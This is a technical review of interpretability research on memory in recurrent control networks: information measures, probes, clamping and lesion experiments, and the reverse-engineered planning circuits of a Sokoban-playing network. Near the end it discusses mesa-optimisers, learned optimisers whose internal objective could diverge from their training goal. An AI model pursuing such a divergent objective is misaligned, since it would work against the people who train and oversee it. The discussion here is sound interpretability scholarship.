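Let E be the state of the world, M the agent's internal state and S the state of its sensors. H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the world, in bits, given the sensor readings alone, and H(E | S, M) is the uncertainty that remains given the internal state as well. R is the difference between the two. A camera that stores exactly what is on its sensor has an R of zero. A T-maze agent that remembers which of two equally likely cues it saw as it moves down a featureless corridor has an R of one bit about the cue.

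R also includes information that M and S provide only in combination. Suppose an object is on the left or the right, and E is whether it has moved since the last step. M stores its old position and S shows its new one. If all four combinations of old and new position are equally likely, neither M nor S alone gives any information about movement, but together they determine it, so R is one bit.

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in evolved agents playing a block-catching game, a variation on the task Beer's agent performed. Blocks fall diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent moves left or right along the bottom row. It has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four upward-looking sensors have a gap in the middle, and most of the patterns they can produce fit a block of either size, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments.

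Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller, each with four sensor units, ten hidden units and two motor units. One was a neural network with tanh units, and the other, called a Markov brain, connected on–off units through evolved logic gates. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, for 10,000 generations per run, and tested every controller on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction. To calculate R, they reduced the world to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was on, which side the block was on, its size and its direction.

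As a baseline, they generated 100,000 random controllers of each kind, and the two kinds had similar scores and R values. Over the generations, score and R rose together, and both rose further in the Markov brains than in the neural networks. Eighteen Markov brains evolved to a perfect score, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. At the end of evolution, R correlated with score across the 200 Markov brains (0.55) but not across the neural networks (−0.10, indistinguishable from zero).

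Marstaller and colleagues suggest that tanh units make it harder to store facts about the world. Their measurement may also have missed information that the neural networks stored. To calculate R, they converted each hidden value to 0 or 1 depending on its sign, so a unit that used 0.2 for a small block and 0.8 for a large one would appear to store nothing, because both values are positive. They argue that rounding does not bias R, but that argument holds for fine divisions, and they used the coarsest possible division, with only two categories.

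They also measured how well the sensor readings at one step predicted the motor outputs at the next. In the Markov brains this fell over evolution after an initial rise, while the variety of motor outputs stayed about the same. Something other than the latest readings was increasingly determining the actions, and it had to pass through the hidden units. This is closer to evidence of use than R is. It still doesn't show which stored fact affected which action. (Whether such stored facts deserve the name "representation", which the study gives them, is a question for a later section.)

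### The hidden state as a gradient of cost

A belief state may contain far more than an agent needs to act. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the hidden state tracks the co-state instead. Let V(x) be the total future cost when the world is in state x and the agent acts optimally from then on. The co-state λ is the gradient of V, so each component is the rate at which future cost rises as the corresponding component of x increases.

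The sliding mass from the first section shows why this could be enough. Suppose time is continuous and the cost at each moment is ½(x² + u²), where x is the position and u is the push. The push acts directly only on the velocity v, so the best push depends only on how future cost changes with velocity. That component of the co-state is x + √2 v, and the best push is its negative. The controller therefore needs only one number at each moment, although a full description of the mass takes two.

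The belief state contains the information that a memory could use, and the co-state is the part of that information that the action requires. An ordinary probe cannot distinguish the two in linear problems such as this one, because if x and v are linearly decodable from h, then so is x + √2 v, whether or not the network computes it.

Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a nonlinear system, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell, whose voltage oscillates without control. The controller observes a noisy voltage and must bring the system to rest. They calculated 500 optimal runs with their co-states, trained controllers with six kinds of recurrent unit, and fitted linear probes from the hidden state to the co-state. Their baseline was a linear fit from the system's true state to the co-state, which gave an R² of 0.870 on the optimal runs. A probe on a hidden state that held only the system's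 state could not score higher. They recalculated the baseline for the states each controller visited.

Among controllers trained for reward alone, only S6, the recurrent unit in Mamba, clearly beat its baseline, by 0.049. The GRU scored 0.870, 0.003 above its baseline, and the LSTM scored 0.727, 0.140 below. The researchers then added a training objective that encouraged each controller to form a hidden state from which a linear map could recover the gradient of the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. This raised the GRU's score to 0.950 and put every design except the linear recurrent unit clearly above its baseline.

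So the co-state better describes what a hidden state can hold than what ordinary training puts there. A hidden state might also beat the baseline without tracking the co-state in particular, because the baseline allows only linear functions of the true state and the hidden state could contain many nonlinear ones. Testing an untrained network with the same inputs would show how much of the margin could arise this way.

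The extra objective raised the average return of the GRU, LSTM and S6 controllers on two simulated humanoids. The gains were largest for the designs whose co-states had become much more decodable in the nerve-cell task, which is some evidence that co-state information helps controllers. But in the nerve-cell task the objective also made the system's ordinary state easier to decode (from 0.929 to 0.985 in the GRU), so better state estimation might explain part of the improvement.

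### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether an agent uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the hidden state and watch the agent's behaviour. A lesion removes a unit, usually by fixing its output at zero. Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value, such as its average over normal runs. A swap copies all or part of the hidden state from one run into another. Zeroing sets the whole hidden state to zero, either once or before every update.

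A stored variable is necessary for a behaviour if removing it, while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged, makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if inserting it into a run that lacks it produces the behaviour. Sufficiency always assumes that the rest of the agent works, since no hidden state can make a robot walk when its motors are off.

*SAGE* (2025) contains a simple case of clamping. A robot arm sorts blocks using camera images and a single number, 0 or 1, that stands for the current stage of the task. When the researchers overrode this number while the images stayed the same, the arm picked red blocks for 0 and blue blocks for 1. There were only three trials of 15 steps each. The result is still easy to interpret because the designers had chosen the number's meaning in advance, whereas in most recurrent controllers a researcher has to find the variable first.

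Copying one agent's memory into another can reveal more about what the memory contains. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) have no vision and still reach their goals in unfamiliar buildings 95 per cent of the time. After one agent had travelled from a start to a target, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent. The second agent made the trip far better than it would have without that memory, in either direction. It also skipped detours that the first agent had taken around obstacles, which it would have repeated if the memory had been just a list of the first agent's moves.

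Li and colleagues tested whether the hidden-state directions most correlated with the path, from the analysis described above, were both sufficient and necessary for an agent to settle on a good route quickly. Their maze-solving GRU keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next. It typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route when it starts with an empty memory, but typically needed only about 50 when they gave it the hidden state of an agent that had already settled in the same maze. When they kept only those directions and randomised everything else, the agent still took about 50 steps, so the directions were sufficient for the speed-up. When they randomised those directions and kept everything else, it took about 250 steps again, so the directions were also necessary.

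Randomising most of the hidden state did no visible harm, and randomising the important directions made the agent behave like a beginner rather than malfunction. These results largely answer a common objection to such experiments, which is that an unnatural hidden state can break a network for reasons unrelated to the variable under study.

The experiment shows only that the starting values along the remaining directions did not matter. It doesn't establish the stronger claim by Li and colleagues that these directions are causally irrelevant to the task. They changed the hidden state only at the start of the episode, and they found elsewhere in the study that a disturbed hidden state soon returns to its usual path. The randomised values may therefore have returned to normal within a few steps and then helped the agent perform the task.

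### Walking without a memory

Zeroing the stored state is a quick test of whether a controller needs it at all. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) compared two LSTM controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. Training traced errors back through 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) for one controller and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for the other. When both were trained with random pushes, the 16-step controller reliably withstood sideways pushes of 3 to 3.5 times the robot's weight. The 4-step controller withstood 1.5 to 2.5 times, depending on the direction.

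The fragile controllers kept walking when Rush and colleagues set the recurrent state to zero. The researchers took this as a sign that these controllers rely more on their sensors and less on recurrence. They report the result in one sentence, without trial numbers.

A later experiment makes that reading less convincing. In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) clamped all the recurrent units of a controller at their averages over the walking cycle. The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second instead of about 2. This controller was apparently the most robust of the four in the study. If so, the ability to walk without a working memory does not distinguish fragile controllers from robust ones.

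Guan and colleagues' humanoid, from the previous section, fell almost immediately under repeated zeroing. One likely reason for the difference is that zeroing also weakened the signals to the humanoid's motors, whereas in an LSTM a new input can strongly affect the output in the same step. The four-legged robot also receives its speed, tilt and joint angles directly, and these appear to be enough for ordinary walking.

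The robot can walk without any of its recurrent units, but it needs seven particular LSTM cells to recover from a hard push. Rush and colleagues pushed it sideways with a force of 3.5 times its weight for 80 milliseconds, at the point in the stride where it almost always recovers by swinging a hind leg out wide. When they clamped those seven cells, recovery fell from 100 per cent to 3 per cent. A claim that a unit is necessary therefore has to specify which behaviour it is necessary for.

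### Backups

Removing units one at a time can miss a cause of the agent's behaviour when units are redundant. If two units both carry the cue and the readout adds their activations, the agent still turns correctly with either one removed. Testing each unit separately would suggest that neither matters, but the agent loses the behaviour when both are removed.

The 128 cells have about 95 billion possible sets of seven, too many to test, so Rush and colleagues sampled combinations at random. In each of 400 parallel trials, they clamped eight random cells, then eight more, and so on until all 128 were clamped. They then compared the recovery rate when each cell was clamped with the average rate, and seven cells stood out.

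They had already tried a method that needs less computation, using gradients to estimate how strongly each unit drives the hind leg's hip joint. It worked well for the LSTM's outputs: clamping the four units with the most unusual contributions after a push cut recovery from 100 to 42 per cent. But it had identified only two of the seven cells. The other five contribute to recovery in some way other than driving that joint, so a search limited to the most conspicuous movement would have missed them.

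A lesion can also have no visible effect because the agent recovers the lost information from its surroundings. If a lesion erases the agent's stored estimate of its position while a landmark is in view, the next observation may restore the estimate before any error shows. This can happen even if the agent had been using the stored estimate until then. A researcher can test whether it was by repeating the lesion with the landmark hidden.

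The replacement value also affects the result. Zero may lie far outside a unit's normal range, and an average is not always safer. For example, two units that follow cos t and sin t trace a circle, and their average is its centre, a state the network never reaches. Rush and colleagues note that their clamping similarly pushes the hidden state towards the centre of its usual loop. So when a robot falls after clamping, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the missing information. Copying values from another real run avoids part of this problem, but combining values from two runs can still produce a state that never occurs naturally.

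### Changing what the agent learns from

Another kind of intervention changes the network's design or its training and compares the agents that result. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the way a network's last action enters its hidden state. (They tested only simple RNNs and GRUs.) In the additive version, the last action adds a fixed amount to each unit's total input:

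h(t) = σ(W x(t) + Wₐ a(t−1) + b)

where x(t) combines the observation with the previous hidden state and σ is a squashing function. In the multiplicative version, each action has its own weight matrix, so the last action determines how the network transforms everything else.

In Ring World, for example, ten positions form a circle and only one is marked. The agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise at random. The network has to predict when the mark will next appear, so it must keep track of the agent's position. If the hidden state stores position as an angle, a clockwise move should rotate it one way and an anticlockwise move the other. A separate matrix for each action can perform these rotations directly, but adding the same amount regardless of position cannot.

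The multiplicative networks predicted best. Schlegel and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, and those of the multiplicative network clustered mainly by position. Those of the best additive network also separated by position, but more strongly by the last action. In a typical additive network, the hidden states did not separate by position at all. The most prominent variable in a hidden state may therefore not be the one the task most needs. However, Schlegel and colleagues plotted only a few networks and judged the plots by eye.

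How much action information helped depended on the task. In a T-maze where the agent moves by compass direction, it hardly mattered, and the GRU without it did best. In a version where the agent has to turn to face the direction it will move, networks without action information failed to learn, and networks with multiplicative updates beat all the others. These comparisons show what kind of update helps a network learn a task, but not which part of a trained network's hidden state produces a given turn.

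In what they call interventions, Schlegel and colleagues changed the experience from which agents learned and did not edit their hidden states. They took trained multiplicative agents and, during further training, forced them to start in a certain direction and take certain actions, such as two steps down the corridor. One group faced the final version immediately, and another went through a planned sequence of easier versions. Preliminary results suggest that such a sequence can make an agent's memory last longer without lengthening the stretches of experience used in training.

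### One step and a whole episode

In a closed loop, a single changed action changes every later observation. By the end of an episode, an edited run and a normal run may differ in almost everything, and most of the differences may have little to do with the edited variable. It helps to measure the edit's immediate effect as well, by restarting the agent from the same moment with the same observation, once with the edit and once without, and comparing the two actions or their probabilities.

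Neither measurement can replace the other. An edit that changes the action at only 2 per cent of steps looks harmless at any one step, but if the changes are independent, 87 per cent of 100-step episodes will contain at least one changed action. An edit may also reverse a turn without changing the result of the episode, because the agent corrects the turn at the next step. In the 2024 robot study, Rush and colleagues pushed the hidden state along its largest principal component at two different moments. One push permanently shifted the timing of the robot's steps, and the effect of the other faded. The robot stayed upright both times, so a count of falls would have shown no effect from either push.

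A researcher can also replay the observations from a normal run to the edited network, so that its changed actions do not affect what it receives. If the effect of the edit lasts under replay, the network's own memory maintains it, whereas an effect that lasts only when the agent acts freely is maintained by the body or the environment. Replay does not show how the agent would perform, because the observations soon stop matching its actions.

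Interpreting Rush and colleagues' experiment on the robot's speed sensor requires both kinds of measurement. They fixed the forward-speed reading at zero while the robot was walking. The immediate effect was a stronger forward drive, because the controller responded as though the robot were too slow. The reading stayed at zero, so the controller repeated this response at every step, and the robot kept accelerating until it fell over. Someone who looked only at the falls might conclude that the signal keeps the robot balanced.

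## The plans a Sokoban-playing network stores in its hidden state

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

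The agent receives the whole board at every step, so unlike an agent in a T-maze, it doesn't need memory to fill in what it cannot see. But finding a safe order of pushes can take more computation than fits into one step, and a controller that keeps unfinished work in its hidden state can continue it at the next step. Researchers have traced this process in one network in unusual detail, from the first fragments of a route to the agent's next move.

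### Three layers, three passes per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A DRC stacks several convolutional LSTM layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs them three times per move, for a total of nine layer updates to the hidden state.

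Each of the three layers has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers with the same layout as the board, so the hidden state contains 96 numbers for every square. In many channels, the numbers are a square or two away from the squares they refer to, and researchers shift them back before plotting. After the third pass, a feedforward block turns the last layer's output into a move.

Training is model-free, meaning nobody gives the network the rules of Sokoban or a procedure for searching through moves. In the most studied version, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

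Guez and colleagues used only the network's behaviour to judge whether it plans. In one test, they forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while agents with a plain LSTM did not improve. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from changes in the hidden state.

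### Pacing before a hard level

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and publicly released their own DRC(3,3) for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They noticed that the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box, which loses 0.1 points per step and makes no progress on the puzzle. They suspected that training had favoured the habit because it gives the network more passes before an irreversible push.

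Several experiments support this. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the circles in its first five steps. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. These agents waited more as the penalty for waiting fell, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

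Waiting for six steps raised the original agent's success rate from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent on medium levels and from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent on hard ones. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which gained an easy point but blocked the rest of the level.

None of this proves that the network uses the time to plan. A reader of *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post by the research organisation FAR AI about these results, suggested that the extra passes might instead act like extra layers in a feedforward network, extracting more complicated features of the current board without looking ahead. Researchers cannot easily distinguish the two explanations from behaviour, but they might be able to by examining the hidden state.

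### Reading future moves, and changing them

For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a separate DRC(3,3) and fitted linear probes to it. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next leave the square, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

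Probes fitted to the hidden state did far better than probes fitted to the observation. Also giving them the hidden state at the eight neighbouring squares helped little, which suggests that the network keeps its plan for a square at that square's position in the hidden state. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few passes, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately over the 15 extra passes.

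To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for boxes and 200 for the agent itself, each with a short route and a slightly longer one. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. Along the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the hidden state at every step. At the start of the long route, they added its direction for the required move. Doing this in the last layer made the agent push the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of levels, compared with 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. In the first layer, the figures were 56.2 and 31.5 per cent, and the result for random vectors varied a lot between vectors.

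The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues had used similar probes on standard hard levels, where a box rarely has just two clear options. Their box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Overwriting its prediction at the box's square produced the intended push 49.3 per cent of the time. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. The agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering. They had edited only one square, so the rest of the old route was still in the hidden state.

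At that point the researchers could read a plan and partly redirect it, but they did not know how the network produced it. They had looked for signs that the network stored several plans at once and compared them, and found none.

### Path channels

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through all 96 channels of the released network by hand, then examined the weights that connect them. They sorted the channels into seven groups. The International Conference on Learning Representations published a revised version of the paper as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

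| Group | Channels | What activity at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more of these directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent, on this square, is about to move in the channel's direction |
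| Next action, pooled | 4 | The same information, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. A route that takes a box two squares down and then one to the right appears as activity on two squares of a box-down channel and on the next square of a box-right channel. Some channels mark a move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one. Each square stores one move, so no single part of the hidden state contains the whole route, and a long route needs no more memory per square than a short one.

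This scheme has difficulty when two boxes must pass through the same square in different directions, so the network uses separate short-term and long-term channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. If the first box will go right from a square and the second will later go down from it, the down move first appears in a long-term channel. Its activity moves to a short-term channel once the first box has gone through.

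The network carries most information from one move to the next in its layers' outputs, which include the path channels, rather than in the cell state, where LSTMs usually keep long-lasting information. When the researchers fixed the cell state at its average value at the first pass of every move, performance dropped by 21 per cent. When they did the same to the layers' outputs, the agent solved no levels.

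### How a route grows

The network's first layers start a route from the observation. They respond to boxes, targets and the agent a few squares away, and activate the path channels near them. In a box-right channel, they activate squares to the right of a box, where the box would go if pushed right, and squares to the left of a target, from which a rightward push would bring a box closer to the target.

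The weights between path channels then lengthen these fragments. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights called a kernel determines how activity at one square affects the squares around it. Suppose a box-right channel is active at square 5 of a row. Pushing a box right from square 5 moves it to square 6, so a forward kernel activates square 6 in the same channel. A box can reach square 5 by being pushed right from square 4, so a backward kernel activates square 4. Repeating these steps extends the fragment at both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels.

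Other kernels add turns to a route by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

A kernel reaches only one square in each direction, so a single update can lengthen a route by at most one square at each end. The network makes several updates per move, so route fragments still grow quickly. On a 20-by-20 board, they extended seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

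The same kernels would extend a route through a wall or past its target, but the observation and the object channels add negative values at these places that cancel this spillover.

The kernels encode where a push takes a box, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a transition model, the component of a planning program that gives the result of each action. But the network works out a route for each box separately. Unlike a typical planning program, it never represents the whole board as it would be after several pushes.

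The clean forward and backward kernel patterns are averages over many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also plotted the individual kernels between box-down channels, and most of them do not show the ideal pattern.

### How a route disappears

The network abandons a bad route using the same weights that built it. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values there stop it. The backward kernel, which normally carries activity from the end of a route towards its beginning, also carries these negative values back. The last squares of the route switch off, then the ones before them, until an alternative can grow from an earlier square. Forward kernels can similarly carry negative values from the beginning of a route to its end.

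Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing a negative value next to a route with a positive one of the same size. If the negative value had been pruning the route, the neighbouring square should keep its activity after the change. This happened in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without those cases.

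The conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* gives a related example, in which a route leads into a wall and negative activity spreads back along the route. When the negative values were removed, the agent ignored the wall.

### Two equally good routes

To show how the network chooses a route, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, either down and then right, or right and then down.

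By the second pass, the first layers have responded to the box and the target, so fragments of both routes are visible. On the box's square, the box-down and box-right channels are about equally active. The extension kernels keep lengthening both routes, with turns at the corners.

Meanwhile, the two directions compete on each square. Every short-term direction channel has a positive connection to itself and negative connections to the others, so a direction that is slightly ahead strengthens itself and weakens the others. In this level, neither route starts with a useful advantage, but the box-down channel's connection to itself is slightly stronger than the box-right channel's.

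A small calculation with invented weights shows that this is enough. Let d and r be the activity for down and right on the box's square, and update them together by

d ← 1.32 d − 0.3 r,  r ← 1.30 r − 0.3 d

If both values start at 0.5, they are about 0.57 and 0.47 after four updates, and 0.91 and 0.18 after eight. In the real network, squashing functions keep the larger value from growing without limit.

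The real network settles on the down direction at the sixth pass, just before the agent's second move. The paths keep developing until the eighth pass, and the right-then-down route fades. When the researchers set the connections between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, neither direction could suppress the other, and both routes stayed active.

Long-term channels do not compete in this way. If they did, a plan to move one box from a square later could lose to a plan to move another box from the same square in a different direction first.

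### From the box's route to the agent's move

The agent has to stand on the correct side of a box to push it. One of the agent-down channels copies the activity of a box-down channel, shifted up by one square, because an agent pushing a box down stands directly above it. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which build a route from the agent to the square where the pushing starts.

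The local next-action channels extract the first move of that route from the agent's square. The network then copies this move across the whole board, so the feedforward layers can read it from any position. This completes the explanation of how the network turns an observation into an action, at least for a move that belongs to a clear route.

### Erasing the carried-over plan

If path channels hold the plan, the agent should do much worse when it loses what those channels carry from one move to the next. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a second copy of the network at every step, giving it the previous observation and an empty hidden state. They then replaced the values in the chosen channels with those from the copy, so the channels contained whatever the network could compute in one step, but nothing older. Setting the channels to zero would have been a poor test, for the reasons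 in the previous section.

Erasing the history of the 59 path channels in this way cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing the history of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it mainly loses the results of earlier computation. Still, 10.5 per cent is too much to ignore, and it means some useful history is stored outside the channels labelled as paths.

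### Overwriting the next move

The researchers also changed the channels' activity to make the agent choose a different move, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 steps. They counted any alternative action as a success, as in the best-case score for the 2024 probes.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
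| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The first two results were expected because these channels come just before the action in the network's computation. The box-movement result is more informative because it confirms that a channel identified by eye as a box's future direction can determine the agent's current action. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that using the channels is more effective than using the probes. The advantage is large for agent movements but only 3.8 percentage points for boxes, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. The main benefit of the channels is that researchers can trace the weights going into and out of them, which is harder to do with a probe's direction.

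The agent-movement channels scored low because they influence the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one.

### A forty-by-forty board

Boards much larger than those in training test whether this account can explain a failure and show how to fix it. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the feedforward layers at the end accept only ten squares by ten. For larger boards, the researchers replaced them with a probe of 135 parameters that reads the next action from the last convolutional layer. (On medium levels, it agreed with the original layers on 77.9 per cent of moves.)

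The network could then solve a 20-by-20 level with a misleading route that it had to abandon, but it failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions because activity in the path channels faded as a route grew longer. Routes rarely extended beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension passed on 90 per cent of the activity, for example, 35 per cent would remain after 10 squares and 4 per cent after 30. The network had not needed to pass on more activity during training because the targets were always fairly close.

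To correct this, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. In the example, this would turn a loss of 10 per cent per square into a gain of 8 per cent. The adjusted network solved the 40-by-40 level. It also solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 25 by 25, whereas the original had failed on every board larger than 15 by 15.

The repair works only for a narrow range of factors. With a factor of 1.4, the route on the 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere changed chaotically. Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, even though these weights supposedly extend routes, which suggests that the explanation is missing something. Either other channels help to keep a route active, or the positive and negative signals have to grow together.

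### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and 21 of the network's channels remain unlabelled. They describe these channels as not very useful in one place, but report elsewhere that they are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels. Their check on the labels suggests that the second description is closer to the truth. They predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board, then added the agent's and boxes' future moves to the prediction. This raised the average correlation with the real activity from 0.16 to 0.40 for the unlabelled channels, and from 0.21 to 0.66 for the box channels. The unlabelled channels therefore also contain information about future moves, in a form that nobody has yet described.

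The agent may push one box part of the way, switch to another, and then return to the first to save walking. The path channels show where each box will go, but the researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change the plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

Only one network has received this full analysis, though an automatic search found similar channels and kernels in networks trained from four other seeds.

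### Is it a learned optimiser?

Training optimises a network by searching for weights that earn more reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the trained network might also carry out its own optimisation, in which case they called it a mesa-optimiser. This matters for AI safety because the network's own objective could differ from the one it was trained on.

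FAR AI's *Pacing outside the box* called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser before anyone had found the path channels. The reader who proposed the feedforward explanation objected that an optimiser, by Hubinger's definition, must search internally through a set of possibilities, and that performing better with more time did not show that the network does this. The 2024 study itself concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Its probes had failed to find a value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with how much work a standard search program needed for the same level.

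*Interpreting learned search* reversed that conclusion. Taufeeque and colleagues now claim that the network settles whether such agents exist, and they identify both a planning process and a learned value function in it. In their talk, they define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion.

Good evidence supports the first half of that definition. In the level with two equal routes, the hidden state holds both routes at the same time. The weights extend them by possible moves, and the network keeps one and discards the other. This is also evidence against the feedforward explanation, at least as a complete account of what the extra time is for.

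It is harder to tell whether the network picks the best plan by a criterion. The proposed value of a route is the strength of its activity, and the network chooses the strongest route. The reward drops by 0.1 points per step, so a value function that matched it should favour shorter solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They placed both routes in the hidden state at the start, without their last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

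In this level, the route's total length did not determine its value. The network still tends to choose short routes in ordinary play, because a route grows by about one square per update, so a shorter one usually connects first and then suppresses its rivals. No stored number represents this preference for short routes.

The process could still be called a search. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, also works without scoring routes by length. It explores outwards evenly from the starting point, so the first route to reach the goal is a shortest one. The Sokoban network is more like this kind of method than like a chess program that scores each line of play and compares the scores.

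The comparison weakens the claim about a value function. The same activity marks which way a box will go and how strongly the network favours that route, so a researcher who raises the route's supposed value also strengthens the plan. No intervention has yet separated the two. The abstract published in 2026 is correspondingly more cautious than the 2025 version, describing a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a transition model without mentioning a value function. In the talk, the researchers speak of "sort of a value function" but still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

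A network can be a learned optimiser and still have a very narrow goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR AI project, describes a network that connects any two points in a maze by eliminating the branches that lead nowhere. The post calls it technically a learned optimiser, but of little use for studying more capable ones, because connecting two points is the only kind of goal it can pursue. The Sokoban network can compare alternatives and abandon a route, but the objective researchers have found in it is almost as narrow. It connects boxes to targets and favours the connection that forms first.

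## Explaining behaviour by fixed points and flow

The explanation of the Sokoban network relies on labels for its channels. Researchers cannot find such labels in many controllers, but they can still explain behaviour by describing how the hidden state moves. For a fixed observation, the update rule sends each hidden state to exactly one next state. Drawing an arrow from each state to the next gives a map of the network's flow for that observation.

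Suppose the cue in a T-maze pushes the hidden state into a region where the network's dynamics always carry it towards the same fixed point, and the readout there produces a left turn. This explains why the agent turns left, even if the fixed point consists of hundreds of values that mean nothing individually.

### Finding where the state stops

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a widely used way to find the fixed points of a large network. They wrote it for continuous time, but it works equally well for networks that update in steps. The researcher picks an observation o, holds it constant and defines

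q(h) = ½ ‖f(h, o) − h‖²

The difference f(h, o) − h is the step the state takes from h, and q is half the squared length of that step, so q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A minimisation program starts from some h and adjusts it to reduce q until no small change reduces it further. Researchers run the program many times, usually starting from hidden states recorded during the task, because fixed points near those states are the most likely to affect behaviour.

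Minimising q can find stable fixed points, fixed points that repel the state in every direction, and saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable points, and running it backwards would find only those that repel in every direction.

Some searches end where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak keep these slow points because a state that barely moves during the whole task is effectively at rest.

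### Eigenvalues and the length of memory

Close to a fixed point h*, the update rule is almost linear. If δ is a small displacement from h*, then

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of the effects that a small change in each old hidden value has on each new one. Along certain directions, J only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ. A displacement along such a direction shrinks if λ is between −1 and 1 and grows if λ is outside that range. The number of steps it takes to shrink to 1/e of its size, or about 37 per cent, is

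τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

An eigenvalue λ of 0.9 gives a memory of about 9.5 steps, and 0.99 gives about 99.5. Memory length is very sensitive to λ near 1, and lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.98 halves it.

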